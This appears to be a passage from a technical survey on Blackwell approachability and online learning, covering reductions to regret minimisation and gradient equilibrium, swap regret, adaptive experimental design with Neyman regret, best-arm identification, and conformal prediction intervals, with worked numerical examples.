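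Shimkin's version removes the problem by penalising long vectors. It adds a multiple of ‖u‖² to the total loss, with a weight that grows like √t. The learner then chooses the same direction as before but often a shorter vector, which doesn't change the experimenter's allocation. The shorter vectors keep the regret to order √T, so the reduction recovers the 1/√T rate, with a constant about 2.8 times larger than in Blackwell's proof.

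### Cones, and the meaning of "equivalent"

Abernethy and colleagues first proved their version of this reduction for cones, sets that contain every nonnegative multiple of each of their points. The nonpositive orthant is one example. The support function of a cone S is zero on the polar cone, the set of directions that have no positive inner product with any point of S, and infinite everywhere else. If the learner chooses uₜ from the polar cone, the loss is −⟨uₜ, fₜ⟩, so an algorithm for online linear optimisation is enough. The distance is again at most regret/T.

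If the target S is bounded and convex but isn't a cone, the experimenter must first turn it into one by adding a coordinate that always equals 1 to every payoff. The new target consists of all nonnegative multiples of the points (1, s) with s in S. This can shrink distances by a factor of up to 1 + ‖S‖, where ‖S‖ is the length of the longest vector in S, so the bound becomes (1 + ‖S‖)·regret/T. For example, suppose the target is the single number 5 and the average payoff is 6. With the extra coordinate, the average becomes (1, 6), which is only 0.196 from the line through (1, 5), although the true distance is 1. If the extra coordinate is 5 instead, the distance is 0.707. Setting this coordinate to ‖S‖ limits the shrinkage to a factor of 2, but it also makes the payoffs longer, which can increase the regret. Shimkin's direct version avoids the extra coordinate. Hu and colleagues build on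 the cone version to approach several convex sets at once.

Approachability and online linear optimisation are equivalent in the sense that an algorithm for either can be used as a black box to solve the other. An experimenter who uses a regret minimiser to solve an approachability problem still has to find an allocation for each direction, as in Blackwell's strategy. Abernethy and colleagues used their reduction between the two problems to build an efficient algorithm for calibrated forecasting, and Perchet showed that calibration is also equivalent to approachability.

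This equivalence doesn't preserve the best possible rate. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* gives an example that can be adapted to two ordinary arms and a third option. The payoff lists the regrets against arms 1 and 2 for the part of the allocation that goes to those arms, and the target is the nonpositive orthant. An experimenter who always chooses the third option gets a payoff of zero, which is in the target. But the reduction's regret problem also includes payoffs that arise only when the experimenter uses arms 1 and 2. In the worst case, regret in that problem grows like √T, so the reduction guarantees only a rate of 1/√T for a target that the experimenter can reach immediately. The paper shows that the gap can remain arbitrarily large even if no option is perfect.

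### Gradient equilibrium

Lee and colleagues proved a similar equivalence for a newer goal, gradient equilibrium. In each round, the learner chooses a decision θₜ and nature returns a vector gₜ(θₜ), typically the gradient of a loss function at θₜ. The decisions achieve gradient equilibrium if the average of these vectors goes to zero.

The two-site example has this form if the loss is (a − b)²/2. The gradient with respect to a is then a − b, so gradient equilibrium means that site A's average share of the samples matches its average share of the cases. Gradient equilibrium is a different goal from low regret. If b alternates between 0 and 1, copying the previous b achieves gradient equilibrium but loses 1/2 in every round after the first, while always choosing a = 1/2 loses only 1/8 per round.

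Gradient equilibrium isn't always possible, since a nonzero gradient that never changes can't average out to zero. Lee and colleagues assume that the gradients g(θ) have length at most L and satisfy a restoring condition. When ‖θ‖ ≥ h, a step against the gradient must not have a component pointing away from the origin, so ⟨θ, −g(θ)⟩ ≤ 0.

To solve such a problem with an approachability algorithm, the learner treats −gₜ(θₜ) as the payoff and the origin as the target. The algorithm supplies a direction, and the learner chooses a decision in that direction at a distance that grows over time. Once this distance exceeds h, the restoring condition guarantees Blackwell's inequality, so the learner doesn't have to know h. If h is 1,000, the inequality can fail in about 1,000 early rounds when the distance in round t is t, but in at most 10 when it is 2ᵗ. The error of Blackwell's strategy still falls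 like 1/√T despite a fixed number of failures.

In the other direction, the experimenter has a target S that is a cone and an algorithm for gradient equilibrium. Each round has four steps:

1. The algorithm proposes a vector x.
2. The experimenter projects x onto the polar cone to get a direction u.
3. The experimenter chooses an allocation that satisfies the half-space condition for u and observes the payoff f.
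4. The algorithm receives −f as its gradient, plus a correction if x was outside the polar cone. The correction points from u towards x and is twice as long as f.

The corrections all lie in S, and so does their average. If the average of everything the algorithm receives is close to zero, the average payoff is close to the average correction, and therefore to S. Lee and colleagues contrast this with the reduction to regret, in which a regret minimiser rules out every direction that could separate the average payoff from S. The new method instead produces a point of S that is close to the average payoff. Other convex targets again require an extra coordinate.

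Both reductions preserve the order of the error rate. Gradient descent with a constant step size η has an error of at most √(L²/T + 2Lh/(ηT)) in a gradient equilibrium problem. The approachability reduction creates a problem in which h is zero and the vectors have length at most 3L, so the distance to a cone is at most 3L/√T. This bound doesn't depend on η, so the experimenter can set η to 1.

More specialised guarantees also carry over from one problem to another. Optimistic regret algorithms, which use a forecast mₜ of each gradient gₜ, give an error of order √(Σ‖gₜ − mₜ‖²)/T, plus a term for early failures of the restoring condition, so the error is small if the gradients are predictable. Algorithms that limit regret on every interval of rounds give an average gradient of order L(1 + √log t)/√n over every interval of n rounds that ends in round t, again plus a term for early failures.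 In the other direction, gradient descent for gradient equilibrium becomes a regret minimiser that achieves the optimal order of regret per round, 1/√T, without tuning and without requiring T or the size of the losses in advance.

The extra coordinate in the reduction from regret is unavoidable in general. Gradient descent solves every one-dimensional gradient equilibrium problem of this type at the rate 1/T, but no algorithm can guarantee regret per round below order 1/√T for one-dimensional decisions. A reduction that kept the number of dimensions the same would contradict this lower bound on regret.

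### Swap regret and the response-based method

Ordinary regret compares the learner with a fixed decision. Swap regret compares the learner with the result of applying one rule to all of their past decisions, such as "use arm 3 whenever you used arm 1". Suppose a learner uses arm 1 for half of the rounds and arm 2 for the rest, with these losses:

| Arm used | Loss of arm 1 | Loss of arm 2 | Loss of arm 3 |
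|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The learner loses 0.5 per round. No fixed arm does better, because arms 1 and 2 each lose 0.75 on average and arm 3 loses 0.5. But playing arm 3 whenever the learner chose arm 1 would reduce the average loss to 0.25, so the swap regret is 0.25 per round.

Anagnostides, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Swap Regret Minimization Through Response-Based Approachability*, consider decisions p from a general convex set in d dimensions and all affine rules that map the set into itself. Their payoff vector contains the loss and every product of a loss coordinate with a decision coordinate. The target set is the convex hull of the payoffs from playing the best decision for each possible loss. If the average payoff is in this set, no affine rule would have reduced the total loss.

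Searching over all the affine rules is computationally intractable for general convex sets. Finding the best decision for a known loss is much easier, and the response-based method of Bernstein and Shimkin needs little else. In the terms used for allocations, the experimenter has a formula that gives an allocation w*(v) with a payoff in S for each move v. The experimenter also keeps a running total U, which starts at zero, and repeats these steps:

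1. Solve the game min over w of max over v of ⟨U, f(w, v)⟩. The solution gives an allocation wₜ and a worst-case move v*.
2. Use wₜ for the next round and observe the payoff fₜ.
3. Compute the reference point sₜ = f(w*(v*), v*), which is in S.
4. Add fₜ − sₜ to U.

Let V be the value of the game in step 1. Because wₜ is optimal, ⟨U, fₜ⟩ ≤ V whatever nature does. By the minimax theorem, V is also the smallest value of ⟨U, f(w, v*)⟩ over all allocations w, so V ≤ ⟨U, sₜ⟩. Together these give

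⟨U, fₜ − sₜ⟩ ≤ 0.

As in Blackwell's proof, this kind of inequality removes the cross term, so the length of U after T rounds is at most M√T. The average of the reference points is in S because S is convex, so the average payoff is within M/√T of S.

Blackwell's hyperplane touches S at the projection of the average payoff. The response-based method uses the hyperplane ⟨U, x⟩ = V, where V is the value of the game. This hyperplane may cut through S, and it is at least as demanding as the supporting hyperplane with the same direction. Suppose site A's share of the samples, a, should be at least half its share of the cases, b, so the target is a ≥ b/2, and the direction is (−2, 1). Blackwell's condition is −2a + b ≤ 0 for all b, which any a of at least 1/2 satisfies. The game's value is −1, so the response-based method requires −2a + b ≤ −1 for all b, which only a = 1 satisfies. The experimenter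 has less freedom in choosing the allocation but never has to compute a projection or a support function.

Anagnostides and colleagues reshape the decision set in a preprocessing step and obtain a swap regret of order d√T, whereas the only earlier efficient method for general convex sets had a bound of order d⁴√T. They also proved that no algorithm can beat order d√T on every convex set once T is at least of order d⁴. The reshaping uses the largest ellipsoid that fits inside a symmetrised copy of the set. This ellipsoid is efficient to compute for an explicitly described polytope, but not for a set that the learner can only query. For allocations among d arms, an older method already achieves order √(Td log d), so the new one is mainly useful for more complicated decisions.

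As with Blackwell's strategy, solving the game to a fixed tolerance ε can leave a distance of about √ε. The paper gives this distance as ε, but its recursion doesn't support that. The tolerance should therefore shrink like 1/T, not like the 1/√T that the paper suggests.

Swap regret is also related to a form of regret that matches approachability exactly. *Rate-Preserving Reductions for Blackwell Approachability* allows comparison rules to produce decisions that the learner could not have made, as long as each rule leaves at least one permitted decision unchanged. Every approachability problem can be translated into a regret problem of this type, and back, with the same error. Some of these regret problems cannot be translated linearly into ordinary or swap regret problems.

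### Which method to use

The table compares the methods for a convex target. M is the diameter of the payoff set and L is the greatest length of any payoff. The bound for gradient descent on directions assumes that the experimenter first removes from S any points that aren't possible payoffs.

| Method | Needed in each round | Bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| Blackwell's strategy | Projection onto S and a half-space allocation | M/√T |
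| Gradient descent on directions (Shimkin) | Furthest point of S in a direction and a half-space allocation | 4√2·M/√T |
| Gradient equilibrium for a cone (Lee and colleagues) | Projection onto the polar cone and a half-space allocation | 3L/√T |
| Response-based method (Bernstein and Shimkin) | Response formula and the solution of a game | M/√T |

If projection takes little computation, as it does for limits on separate losses, Blackwell's strategy is the natural choice because it has no step size to tune and the experimenter doesn't have to know M or T.

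A regret minimiser is better if projecting onto S is hard but finding the furthest point of S in a given direction is easy. For example, if S is the convex hull of 10,000 listed points, finding the furthest one takes 10,000 inner products, whereas projecting means finding the mixture of them closest to the point being projected. To get the bound in the table, the experimenter has to know M to set the step size, but doesn't have to know T.

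A regret minimiser can also be worthwhile when the projection is easy to compute. If the experimenter can forecast payoffs well, an optimistic algorithm brings the average to the target faster. An algorithm with interval guarantees is a better fit if the goal should hold during every long stretch of the experiment, not only by the end. Blackwell's strategy controls only the average since the first round, so a surplus in one month can offset a shortage in another.

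The gradient equilibrium method saves little work for a cone, because projecting onto the polar cone is as hard as projecting onto the cone. The response-based method suits an experimenter who knows how to respond to each move of nature but has no convenient description of S.

With only a few hypotheses, the projection in Vijayan's test is easy to compute, so there is little reason to replace Blackwell's strategy. If there were enough hypotheses to make the projection slow, a regret minimiser could choose the directions instead, because the proof that the distance is at most regret/T uses only the half-space condition and the convexity of S.

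## Setting allocations with no-regret algorithms

An experimenter can also choose allocations with an online learning algorithm that uses a single loss instead of a vector payoff and a target set. The algorithm is designed to do almost as well as the best fixed allocation in hindsight. This approach works for estimating a treatment effect precisely, and a related method finds the best arm at a chosen confidence level.

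### Neyman regret

Suppose each of T participants receives a treatment with probability p and a control otherwise. Outcomes have mean zero, with a standard deviation of σ₁ = 2 under treatment and σ₀ = 1 under control. The variance of the estimated effect depends on p through the variance factor

σ₁²/p + σ₀²/(1 − p).

At p = 1/2 the factor is 8 + 2 = 10. The Neyman allocation, p = 2/3, reduces it to 6 + 3 = 9, so the experiment needs about a tenth fewer participants.

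The experimenter rarely knows the standard deviations in advance. Dai, Gradu and Harshaw (2023), in *CLIP-OGD*, turn the choice of p into a problem in online convex optimisation. Participant t has two potential outcomes, yₜ(1) under treatment and yₜ(0) under control. Both exist before the experiment starts, but the experimenter sees only one of them. If the experimenter uses the probability pₜ, the loss is fₜ(pₜ), where

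fₜ(p) = yₜ(1)²/p + yₜ(0)²/(1 − p).

The Neyman regret is the total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed probability:

Σ fₜ(pₜ) − min over p of Σ fₜ(p).

The expected Neyman regret divided by T² equals the extra variance compared with the best fixed probability. In the example, an experimenter who always uses p = 1/2 has a regret of about 1 per participant, so the extra variance does not shrink relative to the total variance. If the regret grows more slowly than T, the extra variance becomes negligible relative to the total.

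### Clip-OGD

Dai and colleagues' algorithm, Clip-OGD, is a version of online gradient descent. It starts at p₁ = 1/2 and repeats these steps:

1. Treat participant t with probability pₜ and observe the outcome Yₜ.
2. Estimate the slope of fₜ at pₜ as −Yₜ²/pₜ³ if the participant received the treatment, or Yₜ²/(1 − pₜ)³ if the participant received the control.
3. Subtract η times this estimate from pₜ, where η = 1/√T.
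4. If the result is below δₜ₊₁ or above 1 − δₜ₊₁, move it to the nearer of these two limits. The margin is δₜ = ½t^(−1/α), with α = √(5 log T).

The true slope is −yₜ(1)²/pₜ² + yₜ(0)²/(1 − pₜ)², which depends on both outcomes. Only one is observed, and the extra power in step 2 corrects for this, so the estimate equals the true slope on average. With T = 10,000 and pₜ = 0.5, a treated participant with an outcome of 0.5 gives a slope estimate of −2 and raises the treatment probability to 0.52. Large outcomes therefore raise the probability of assigning the arm in which they were observed.

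The clipping in step 4 prevents very large updates. If pₜ were 0.05, the same outcome would give a slope of −2,000 and an update of 20, even though a probability can only range from 0 to 1. With T = 10,000, clipping keeps the probability between about 0.25 and 0.75 at participant 100, and between about 0.13 and 0.87 at the end. The limits have to widen because the best probability may be close to 0 or 1.

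Dai and colleagues proved that the expected Neyman regret grows like √T, up to a factor that grows more slowly than any power of T. They assume the outcomes' second and fourth moments stay within fixed bounds and the two potential outcomes are not perfectly negatively correlated. The experimenter doesn't need to know the bounds, and the outcomes may drift during the experiment.

The extra factor from the clipping rule is about exp(√(5 log T)), which is almost 900 for T = 10,000. If we ignore the constants, the bound falls below T only once T reaches nearly 500 million. The method can still work well in smaller experiments, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

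Dai and colleagues ran simulations with data on 2,961 clients of an Egyptian microfinance organisation, expanded to 14,445 units. Clip-OGD needed about 4,000 participants to match the variance under equal probabilities, and its variance approached the Neyman optimum with more participants. A two-stage design, which used equal probabilities for the first T^(1/3) participants and then fixed its estimate of the best probability, stayed far from the optimum. When they swapped the two potential outcomes of the first 100 participants, the two-stage design did worse than equal probabilities even in large samples, while Clip-OGD was hardly affected. They also proved that unrepresentative early participants can make the Neyman regret of a two-stage design grow in proportion to T.

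### Estimating the effect from adaptive data

After an adaptive experiment, comparing the two groups' unadjusted averages can be misleading. Suppose the treatment has no effect, but every outcome is 0 for the first 500 participants and 10 for the next 500. If the treatment probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8 at the halfway point, the treated group has about 250 early and 400 late participants, with an average outcome of 6.2. The control group has about 250 early and 100 late participants, with an average of 2.9. The averages differ by 3.3 only because a larger share of the treated group arrived in the second half.

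The adaptive Horvitz–Thompson estimator corrects this by dividing each outcome by the probability of the assignment that produced it. A treated participant contributes Yₜ/pₜ, a control participant contributes −Yₜ/(1 − pₜ), and the estimate is the average of these contributions. In the second half of the example, 400 treated participants contribute 12.5 each and 100 control participants contribute −50 each, so the total is zero, as it should be. The estimator is unbiased under any adaptive rule that keeps the probabilities strictly between 0 and 1.

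The variance of Clip-OGD's estimator depends on the squares of the outcomes, not just on their spread around the mean. Suppose every outcome is exactly 2 under treatment and 1 under control. With equal groups, comparing the average outcomes would give the exact effect, 1. Clip-OGD's loss is smallest at a treatment probability of p = 2/3, where each treated participant contributes 3 to the estimate and each control participant contributes −3. The expected contribution is still 1, but its variance is 8. If the experimenter first subtracts 1.5 from every outcome, the best probability becomes 1/2 and everyone contributes exactly 1. More generally, the experimenter can subtract a guess of the typical outcome, chosen before the experiment, without biasing the estimate.

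Lin and colleagues use a related correction. They sample all arms equally in a pilot, then apply probability weights only to deviations from each arm's pilot mean. With this correction, the best allocation again depends mainly on the variances.

Confidence intervals are also difficult to construct because the variance of the Horvitz–Thompson estimator depends on the correlation between the two potential outcomes, which the experimenter can't observe. Dai and colleagues therefore estimate an upper bound on the variance. The 95% interval they prove valid extends 4.47 estimated standard errors on each side, compared with 1.96 for an interval based on the normal distribution. Narrowing the first interval to the width of the second would take about five times as many participants, far more than the Neyman allocation saves in the first example. Intervals based on the normal distribution had the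 right coverage in simulations, but Dai and colleagues advise caution in using them until that coverage is proved.

### Faster rates and overlapping groups

Noarov, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Neyman Regret Guarantees for Adaptive Experimental Design*, reduce the regret from roughly √T to roughly log T. They keep Clip-OGD's steps but replace the constant step size with 1/(2c²t), where c comes from stronger assumptions:

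- No outcome is larger than C in absolute value.
- For every participant, yₜ(1)² + yₜ(0)² is at least c².
- The average squared outcome under each treatment is at least c².

The second assumption ensures that every loss curves upwards by at least a fixed amount. An error in the probability then clearly increases the loss, and steps that shrink like 1/t can converge to the best value. But the assumption can fail in ordinary experiments. If success is coded as 1 and failure as 0, anyone who would fail under both treatments violates it.

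The method doesn't need T in advance, but its step size requires a value for c. The clipping margin is 1/h(t), where h is an increasing function that the experimenter chooses. The regret bound is of order

h(T)⁵ log T + t₀²,

where t₀ is the time at which h reaches 1 + C/c. If h grows slowly, the first term is small, but the limits may take a long time to widen enough to include the best probability. The fifth power is again costly. With the h that Noarov and colleagues use in their experiments, the first term is about 94,000 for T = 50,000, before any constants.

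Dai and colleagues conjectured that √T was the best possible rate. The new result doesn't settle the conjecture under their original assumptions. But Noarov and colleagues say that a modified design can come within any chosen percentage of the optimal variance at the faster rate, even under the weaker lower bound on outcomes.

They tested both methods on normally distributed outcomes with means of 2 and 1 and equal standard deviations. When the standard deviation was 0.1, the new method's regret quickly fell to almost zero, while the original's kept growing. When the standard deviation was 10, the new method's regret stayed high for most of the 50,000 rounds. On the microfinance data, the new method's probabilities varied less between runs and settled near the optimum, and its average regret approached zero, while the original's did not.

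An experimenter may also want precise estimates for groups of participants, such as women and people over 60. These groups can overlap, and the treatment probability that suits one may not suit the other. Noarov and colleagues' multi-group design, MGATE, runs a separate copy of the revised Clip-OGD for each group. It sets each participant's treatment probability to a weighted average of the probabilities from the groups they belong to. For a woman over 60, if the two copies give 0.7 and 0.5, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the treatment probability is 0.65. Because the loss is convex, the loss at 0.65 is no greater than the same weighted average of the losses at 0.7 and 0.5.

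Regret matching sets the weights among the groups the participant belongs to. A group's regret measures how much better its own proposals would have done for its members. The weights therefore satisfy Blackwell's condition for the set where each group's estimated regret is at most zero. The paper derives the rule from online linear optimisation and doesn't present it as approachability.

MGATE's regret in every group grows at most like √(GT) for G groups, apart from the clipping factor. It had the lowest regret in each group on the microfinance data, but this test favored it because Noarov and colleagues defined the groups using both potential outcomes, which a real experimenter could never observe together.

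### When adapting beats equal sampling

Lin and colleagues give a more practical test for small experiments. They study a two-stage design that samples each arm equally in a pilot, then divides the remaining samples according to the Neyman allocation estimated from the pilot. Let S be the sum of the K arms' standard deviations and V the sum of their variances. If the standard deviations were known, switching from equal shares to the Neyman allocation would reduce the total variance factor from KV to S². For two arms with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the factor would fall from 10 to 9.

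Adapting causes two kinds of loss. The estimated shares differ from the ideal ones, and small sampling probabilities magnify errors in the pilot means. The two-stage design beats equal sampling exactly when these losses, averaged over the samples after the pilot, are less than KV − S². For normally distributed outcomes, Lin and colleagues derive an exact condition on the pilot size that doesn't depend on the total budget.

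| Standard deviations | Smallest total pilot | Largest possible reduction in error |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 1 | 16 | 10% |
| 1, 1, 1, 5 | 12 | 43% |
| 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 | 80 | 18% |
| 3, 3, 3, 4 | 260 | 1.7% |

In the last row, the arms are almost equally variable, so the experimenter needs a large pilot to gain very little from adapting.

A pilot that is too small can increase the error. In simulations with four arms, standard deviations of 1, 1, 1 and 5, and 500 samples in total, a pilot of 8 samples (two per arm) more than doubled the mean squared error compared with equal sampling. In theory the expected error is infinite in this case, because a standard deviation estimated from two samples can be arbitrarily close to zero. A pilot of 12 reduced the error by 12%, and a pilot of 28 by 32%.

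These gains are only in accuracy. An algorithm designed to give participants the better treatment may estimate the treatment effect poorly. Dai and colleagues proved that if an algorithm's regret in outcomes is always at most of order √T, its Neyman regret must be at least of order T^1.5 for some outcomes. The variance of the estimated effect then shrinks no faster than 1/√T, instead of the usual 1/T.

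Lin and colleagues' simplest way to balance estimation error against regret is to mix a standard no-regret algorithm with deliberate exploration. In round t, the experimenter explores with probability about t^(−1/3), which is 10% at round 1,000, and otherwise follows the algorithm. The joint loss, a weighted sum of estimation error and average regret, then shrinks like N^(−1/3) for N samples. The best fixed allocation chosen with full knowledge of the arms achieves the same rate.

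Methods with the same rate can perform differently. In a simulation with eight arms and 1,000 samples, the simple mixture had a joint loss of 1.78, no better than the 1.77 from equal sampling. A version that adjusted its exploration to the estimated means and standard deviations reached 1.58. Recomputing the whole allocation from the estimates gave 1.45, and the best fixed allocation gave 1.38.

### The best arm as a game

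In fixed-confidence best-arm identification, the experimenter keeps sampling until the probability of naming the wrong arm is at most ε. The experimenter can stop only after collecting enough evidence against every alternative, meaning every set of distributions for the arms under which a different arm would be best.

Let dₐ(λ) be the Kullback–Leibler divergence from arm a's true distribution to its distribution under the alternative λ. With allocation w, each sample provides an average of Σ w(a)dₐ(λ) units of evidence against λ. The best allocation maximises the evidence against the hardest alternative:

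F* = max over w of min over λ of Σ w(a)dₐ(λ).

Garivier and Kaufmann showed that every reliable method needs at least about log(1/ε)/F* samples on average when ε is small. Here F* is the value of a game between an experimenter who picks w and an opponent who picks λ. The opponent chooses an explanation for the data, so it differs from nature, which chooses the data.

Suppose three arms have normally distributed outcomes with variance 1 and means of 1, 0 and 0. The hardest alternative involving arms 1 and 2 moves their means until they meet at the average weighted by their shares. The evidence per sample against it is

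½ · w(1)w(2)/(w(1) + w(2)),

and the formula for arms 1 and 3 is similar. The best allocation is about (0.414, 0.293, 0.293), with F* = 0.0858. For ε = 1%, log(1/ε)/F* is about 54 samples. Equal shares give 0.0833, or about 55 samples. Arm 1 deserves a larger share because it appears in both comparisons.

### Two learners

Degenne, Koolen and Ménard (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Pure Exploration by Solving Games*, let online learning find the allocation. In one version, the experimenter's side is a no-regret algorithm and the opponent always picks the hardest alternative:

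1. The algorithm proposes an allocation wₜ.
2. The opponent finds the alternative λₜ against which wₜ provides the least evidence, according to the current estimates.
3. The experimenter samples an arm so that the counts follow the sum of the proposed allocations.
4. The algorithm receives a reward for each arm, equal to an optimistic estimate of dₐ(λₜ).

The roles can also be reversed, with a no-regret algorithm choosing the alternatives and the experimenter choosing the best arm in response.

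To see why this works, suppose for a moment that the true distributions are known. Let ⟨w, d(λ)⟩ be the evidence per sample, and let w* be an allocation that achieves F*. For any alternative λ, the total evidence after t rounds satisfies

Σ ⟨wₛ, d(λ)⟩ ≥ Σ ⟨wₛ, d(λₛ)⟩ ≥ Σ ⟨w*, d(λₛ)⟩ − regret ≥ tF* − regret.

The first inequality holds because λₛ was the hardest alternative for wₛ. The second follows from the definition of regret, and the third holds because w* provides at least F* against every alternative. If the regret grows like √t, the evidence per sample falls short of F* by at most order 1/√t.

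In a real experiment the distributions are unknown, so the experimenter uses estimates. The optimistic rewards keep the algorithm from dropping an arm because of a few misleading results. Degenne and colleagues bounded the expected number of samples for any ε, not only in the limit, and the leading term of their bound matches the lower bound. Their method also avoids solving the whole maximisation after every sample, which Garivier and Kaufmann's method requires.

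### Frank–Wolfe Self-Play

Liu, Qin and You (2025), in *Pure Exploration via Frank-Wolfe Self-Play*, replace the no-regret algorithm with simple greedy choices on both sides. They group the alternatives into a finite number of scenarios, such as "arm 2 is really better than arm 1". The opponent, whom they call the skeptic, spreads weights μ over these scenarios. If D(w, x) is the least evidence per sample against any alternative in scenario x, the payoff is

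F(w, μ) = Σ μ(x)D(w, x).

Here w is the vector of current sample shares, and μ records how often the skeptic has chosen each scenario. In each round, the skeptic chooses the scenario with the smallest D(w, x), and the experimenter samples the arm for which a small increase in share would raise F fastest. This method requires no step-size tuning, projection or separate tracking rule.

The skeptic's weights are essential. Ordinary Frank–Wolfe, a standard optimisation method, considers only the hardest scenario in each round. In the three-arm example, it compares arm 1 with whichever of arms 2 and 3 has fewer samples, then samples the less-sampled arm of that pair. The shares therefore approach one third each, which isn't optimal. With weights of 1/2 on both scenarios, the derivative at equal shares is 0.125 for arm 1 and 0.0625 for each of the other arms. The experimenter therefore samples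 arm 1 until its share reaches 0.414, where all three derivatives equal 0.0858.

The method can also learn to give the best arm no samples. Suppose two unknown quantities are 1 and 0. Arm 1 measures the first quantity, arm 2 measures the second, and arm 3 measures the first multiplied by −2, all with noise of variance 1. Arm 1 has the highest mean, but one sample from arm 3 gives as much information about the first quantity as four samples from arm 1. The best allocation is (0, 2/3, 1/3), with F* = 2/9. Dividing the samples equally between arms 1 and 2 gives only 1/8, so it takes 78% more samples. Methods that always give many samples to the apparent best arm do poorly here.

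Liu and colleagues proved that F(w, μ) converges to F* for separate arms with outcomes from a one-parameter exponential family, and for normally distributed outcomes whose means depend linearly on shared unknowns. The regret argument for two learners doesn't cover this method, because greedy players can have regret that grows linearly with the number of rounds. Liu and colleagues instead analyzed a continuous-time version of the game, in which an upper bound on the distance from equilibrium decays exponentially, and then showed that the actual updates stay close to the continuous path.

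The theorem gives no convergence rate, and it assumes that every update uses the true parameters, which the experimenter in a real experiment is trying to learn. Liu and colleagues also propose a version that draws parameters from a Bayesian posterior. They have no proof that this version converges, but it did in simulations of two examples over 10 million rounds, more slowly than the known-parameter version in one of them.

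### Comparison with approachability

None of these papers explicitly uses Blackwell's strategy, although MGATE's group weights follow the same rule. The table compares their guarantees and requirements with those of approachability.

| Method | What it guarantees | For which data | What the experimenter must know | Work in each round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blackwell's strategy | Average payoff within M/√T of the target, in every run with exact shares | Any sequence, even one that reacts to the allocations | A target that passes the half-space condition, and nature's possible moves | Projection and a half-space allocation |
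| Clip-OGD (Dai and colleagues) | Variance close to that of the best fixed probability | Any list of outcomes fixed in advance, with bounded moments | T | One slope estimate and clipping |
| Revised Clip-OGD (Noarov and colleagues) | The same, with regret close to log T | Any list fixed in advance that meets the stronger bounds | A value for c | One slope estimate and clipping |
| Two learners (Degenne, Koolen and Ménard) | Error probability of at most ε, with close to the fewest samples when ε is small | Independent samples from fixed distributions | The family of distributions, and ε | One learning step and the hardest alternative |
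| Frank–Wolfe Self-Play (Liu and colleagues) | Payoff converges to F*, with no rate | No data, because the theorem assumes known parameters | The true parameters, or a prior for the simulated version | The weakest scenario and one derivative per arm |

Clip-OGD needs to observe only one of each participant's two outcomes, whereas Blackwell's strategy needs the full vector payoff after each round. But Clip-OGD's guarantee holds only on average over the random assignments, and it assumes that earlier assignments don't affect later outcomes. It therefore doesn't apply if treating one participant changes how the next one responds.

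The no-regret methods also give guarantees only for the loss they minimise. Neyman regret does not penalise giving most participants the worse treatment, as in the earlier example of the noisier but inferior drug. An experimenter who also wants to limit harm could make harm a second coordinate of a vector payoff.

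## Target sets in other sequential decisions

Researchers have also written goals as target sets in forecasting, online retail and sequential testing. In these applications, nature may be less adversarial than in the worst case, the payoff may be partly hidden, there may be several target sets, or the experiment may have no planned end.

### Prediction intervals that are valid and short

A forecaster predicting tomorrow's electricity demand may want an interval that rarely misses the true value. Conformal prediction builds this interval from the errors of past predictions. With nine past errors and a miss limit of 25%, it extends the interval by the eighth-smallest error on each side of the prediction. If the new error is equally likely to take any of the ten places among the old ones, the interval misses 20% of the time. This assumes the data are exchangeable, meaning their order carries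 no information, which is no longer true after a lasting change in demand.

Adaptive conformal inference (ACI), which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, adjusts the interval after every outcome. It keeps a working miss level αₜ and updates it by

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ − γ(missₜ − α),

where α is the miss limit, γ is a step size, and missₜ is 1 if the interval missed and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.05, a miss lowers the level by 0.045, which lengthens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.005. When we add up the updates, the intermediate levels cancel, as they did for the copying rule at two sites. So for any sequence of outcomes, the miss rate after T rounds is within (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(γT) of α. If α₁ = 0.1, this is 0.019 after 1,000 rounds.

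A forecaster can meet the limit on the miss rate with useless intervals, by giving the widest possible interval 90% of the time and an empty one 10% of the time. Principato and Stoltz (2025) therefore treat length as a second goal in *Blackwell's Approachability for Sequential Conformal Inference*. The forecaster chooses one of the intervals that the past errors define, and nature chooses the outcome. The payoff is the pair (miss, length), and the target set requires a miss rate of at most α and an average length of at most ℓ.

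How small ℓ can be depends on what nature is allowed to do. If no error can exceed L, the widest interval has length 2L, and using it in a fraction 1 − α of rounds, with empty intervals in the rest, gives an average length of (1 − α)2L. Principato and Stoltz proved that no method can guarantee less against an unrestricted nature. Nature can put every outcome further from the prediction than any past error, so only the widest interval covers it and the response condition fails for any smaller ℓ. With L = 10 and α = 0.1, the limit is 18, close to the full width of 20.

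### When nature uses only some of its moves

Bernstein, Mannor and Shimkin introduced opportunistic approachability in 2014. It gives a better guarantee if nature's moves stay in a convex set Q that the experimenter doesn't know. The experimenter starts with a response formula, as in the response-based method. The target is the convex hull of the payoffs from responding to the moves in Q, so it shrinks when Q does.

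Principato and Stoltz apply this to intervals in a method called BO-ACI. Nature's move is the place that the new error takes among the past ones. Each round has three steps:

1. A forecasting algorithm assigns a probability to each place.
2. The forecaster chooses the shortest interval whose miss probability under this forecast is at most α.
3. After the outcome, the algorithm learns which place occurred.

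Suppose again that there are nine past errors and the limit is 25%. If the forecast gives a 20% chance that the new error will exceed all the old ones and a 10% chance that it will fall between the two largest, the interval must extend to the largest past error, because stopping at the eighth-smallest would give a miss probability of 30%.

The forecasts must be calibrated, so that in the rounds with a given forecast, the places occur about as often as it predicted. The average payoff in those rounds is then close to what the response formula promises. Calibrated forecasts also settle near Q if nature's moves do. BO-ACI keeps the long-run miss rate at or below α in every case, and the average length depends on the data:

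| Data | Long-run limit on average length |
|---|---|
| Exchangeable | Standard conformal interval |
| Very slightly different from the past | Next longer available interval |
| A new but stable distribution | Shortest available interval that is valid for it |
| Switching between several regimes | Roughly the longest interval that any one regime needs |
| Unrestricted | 2L |

The second row covers only very small changes in probability. With 99 past errors, the probability of any event must differ from its past value by less than 0.005, and this tolerance shrinks as the number of past errors grows.

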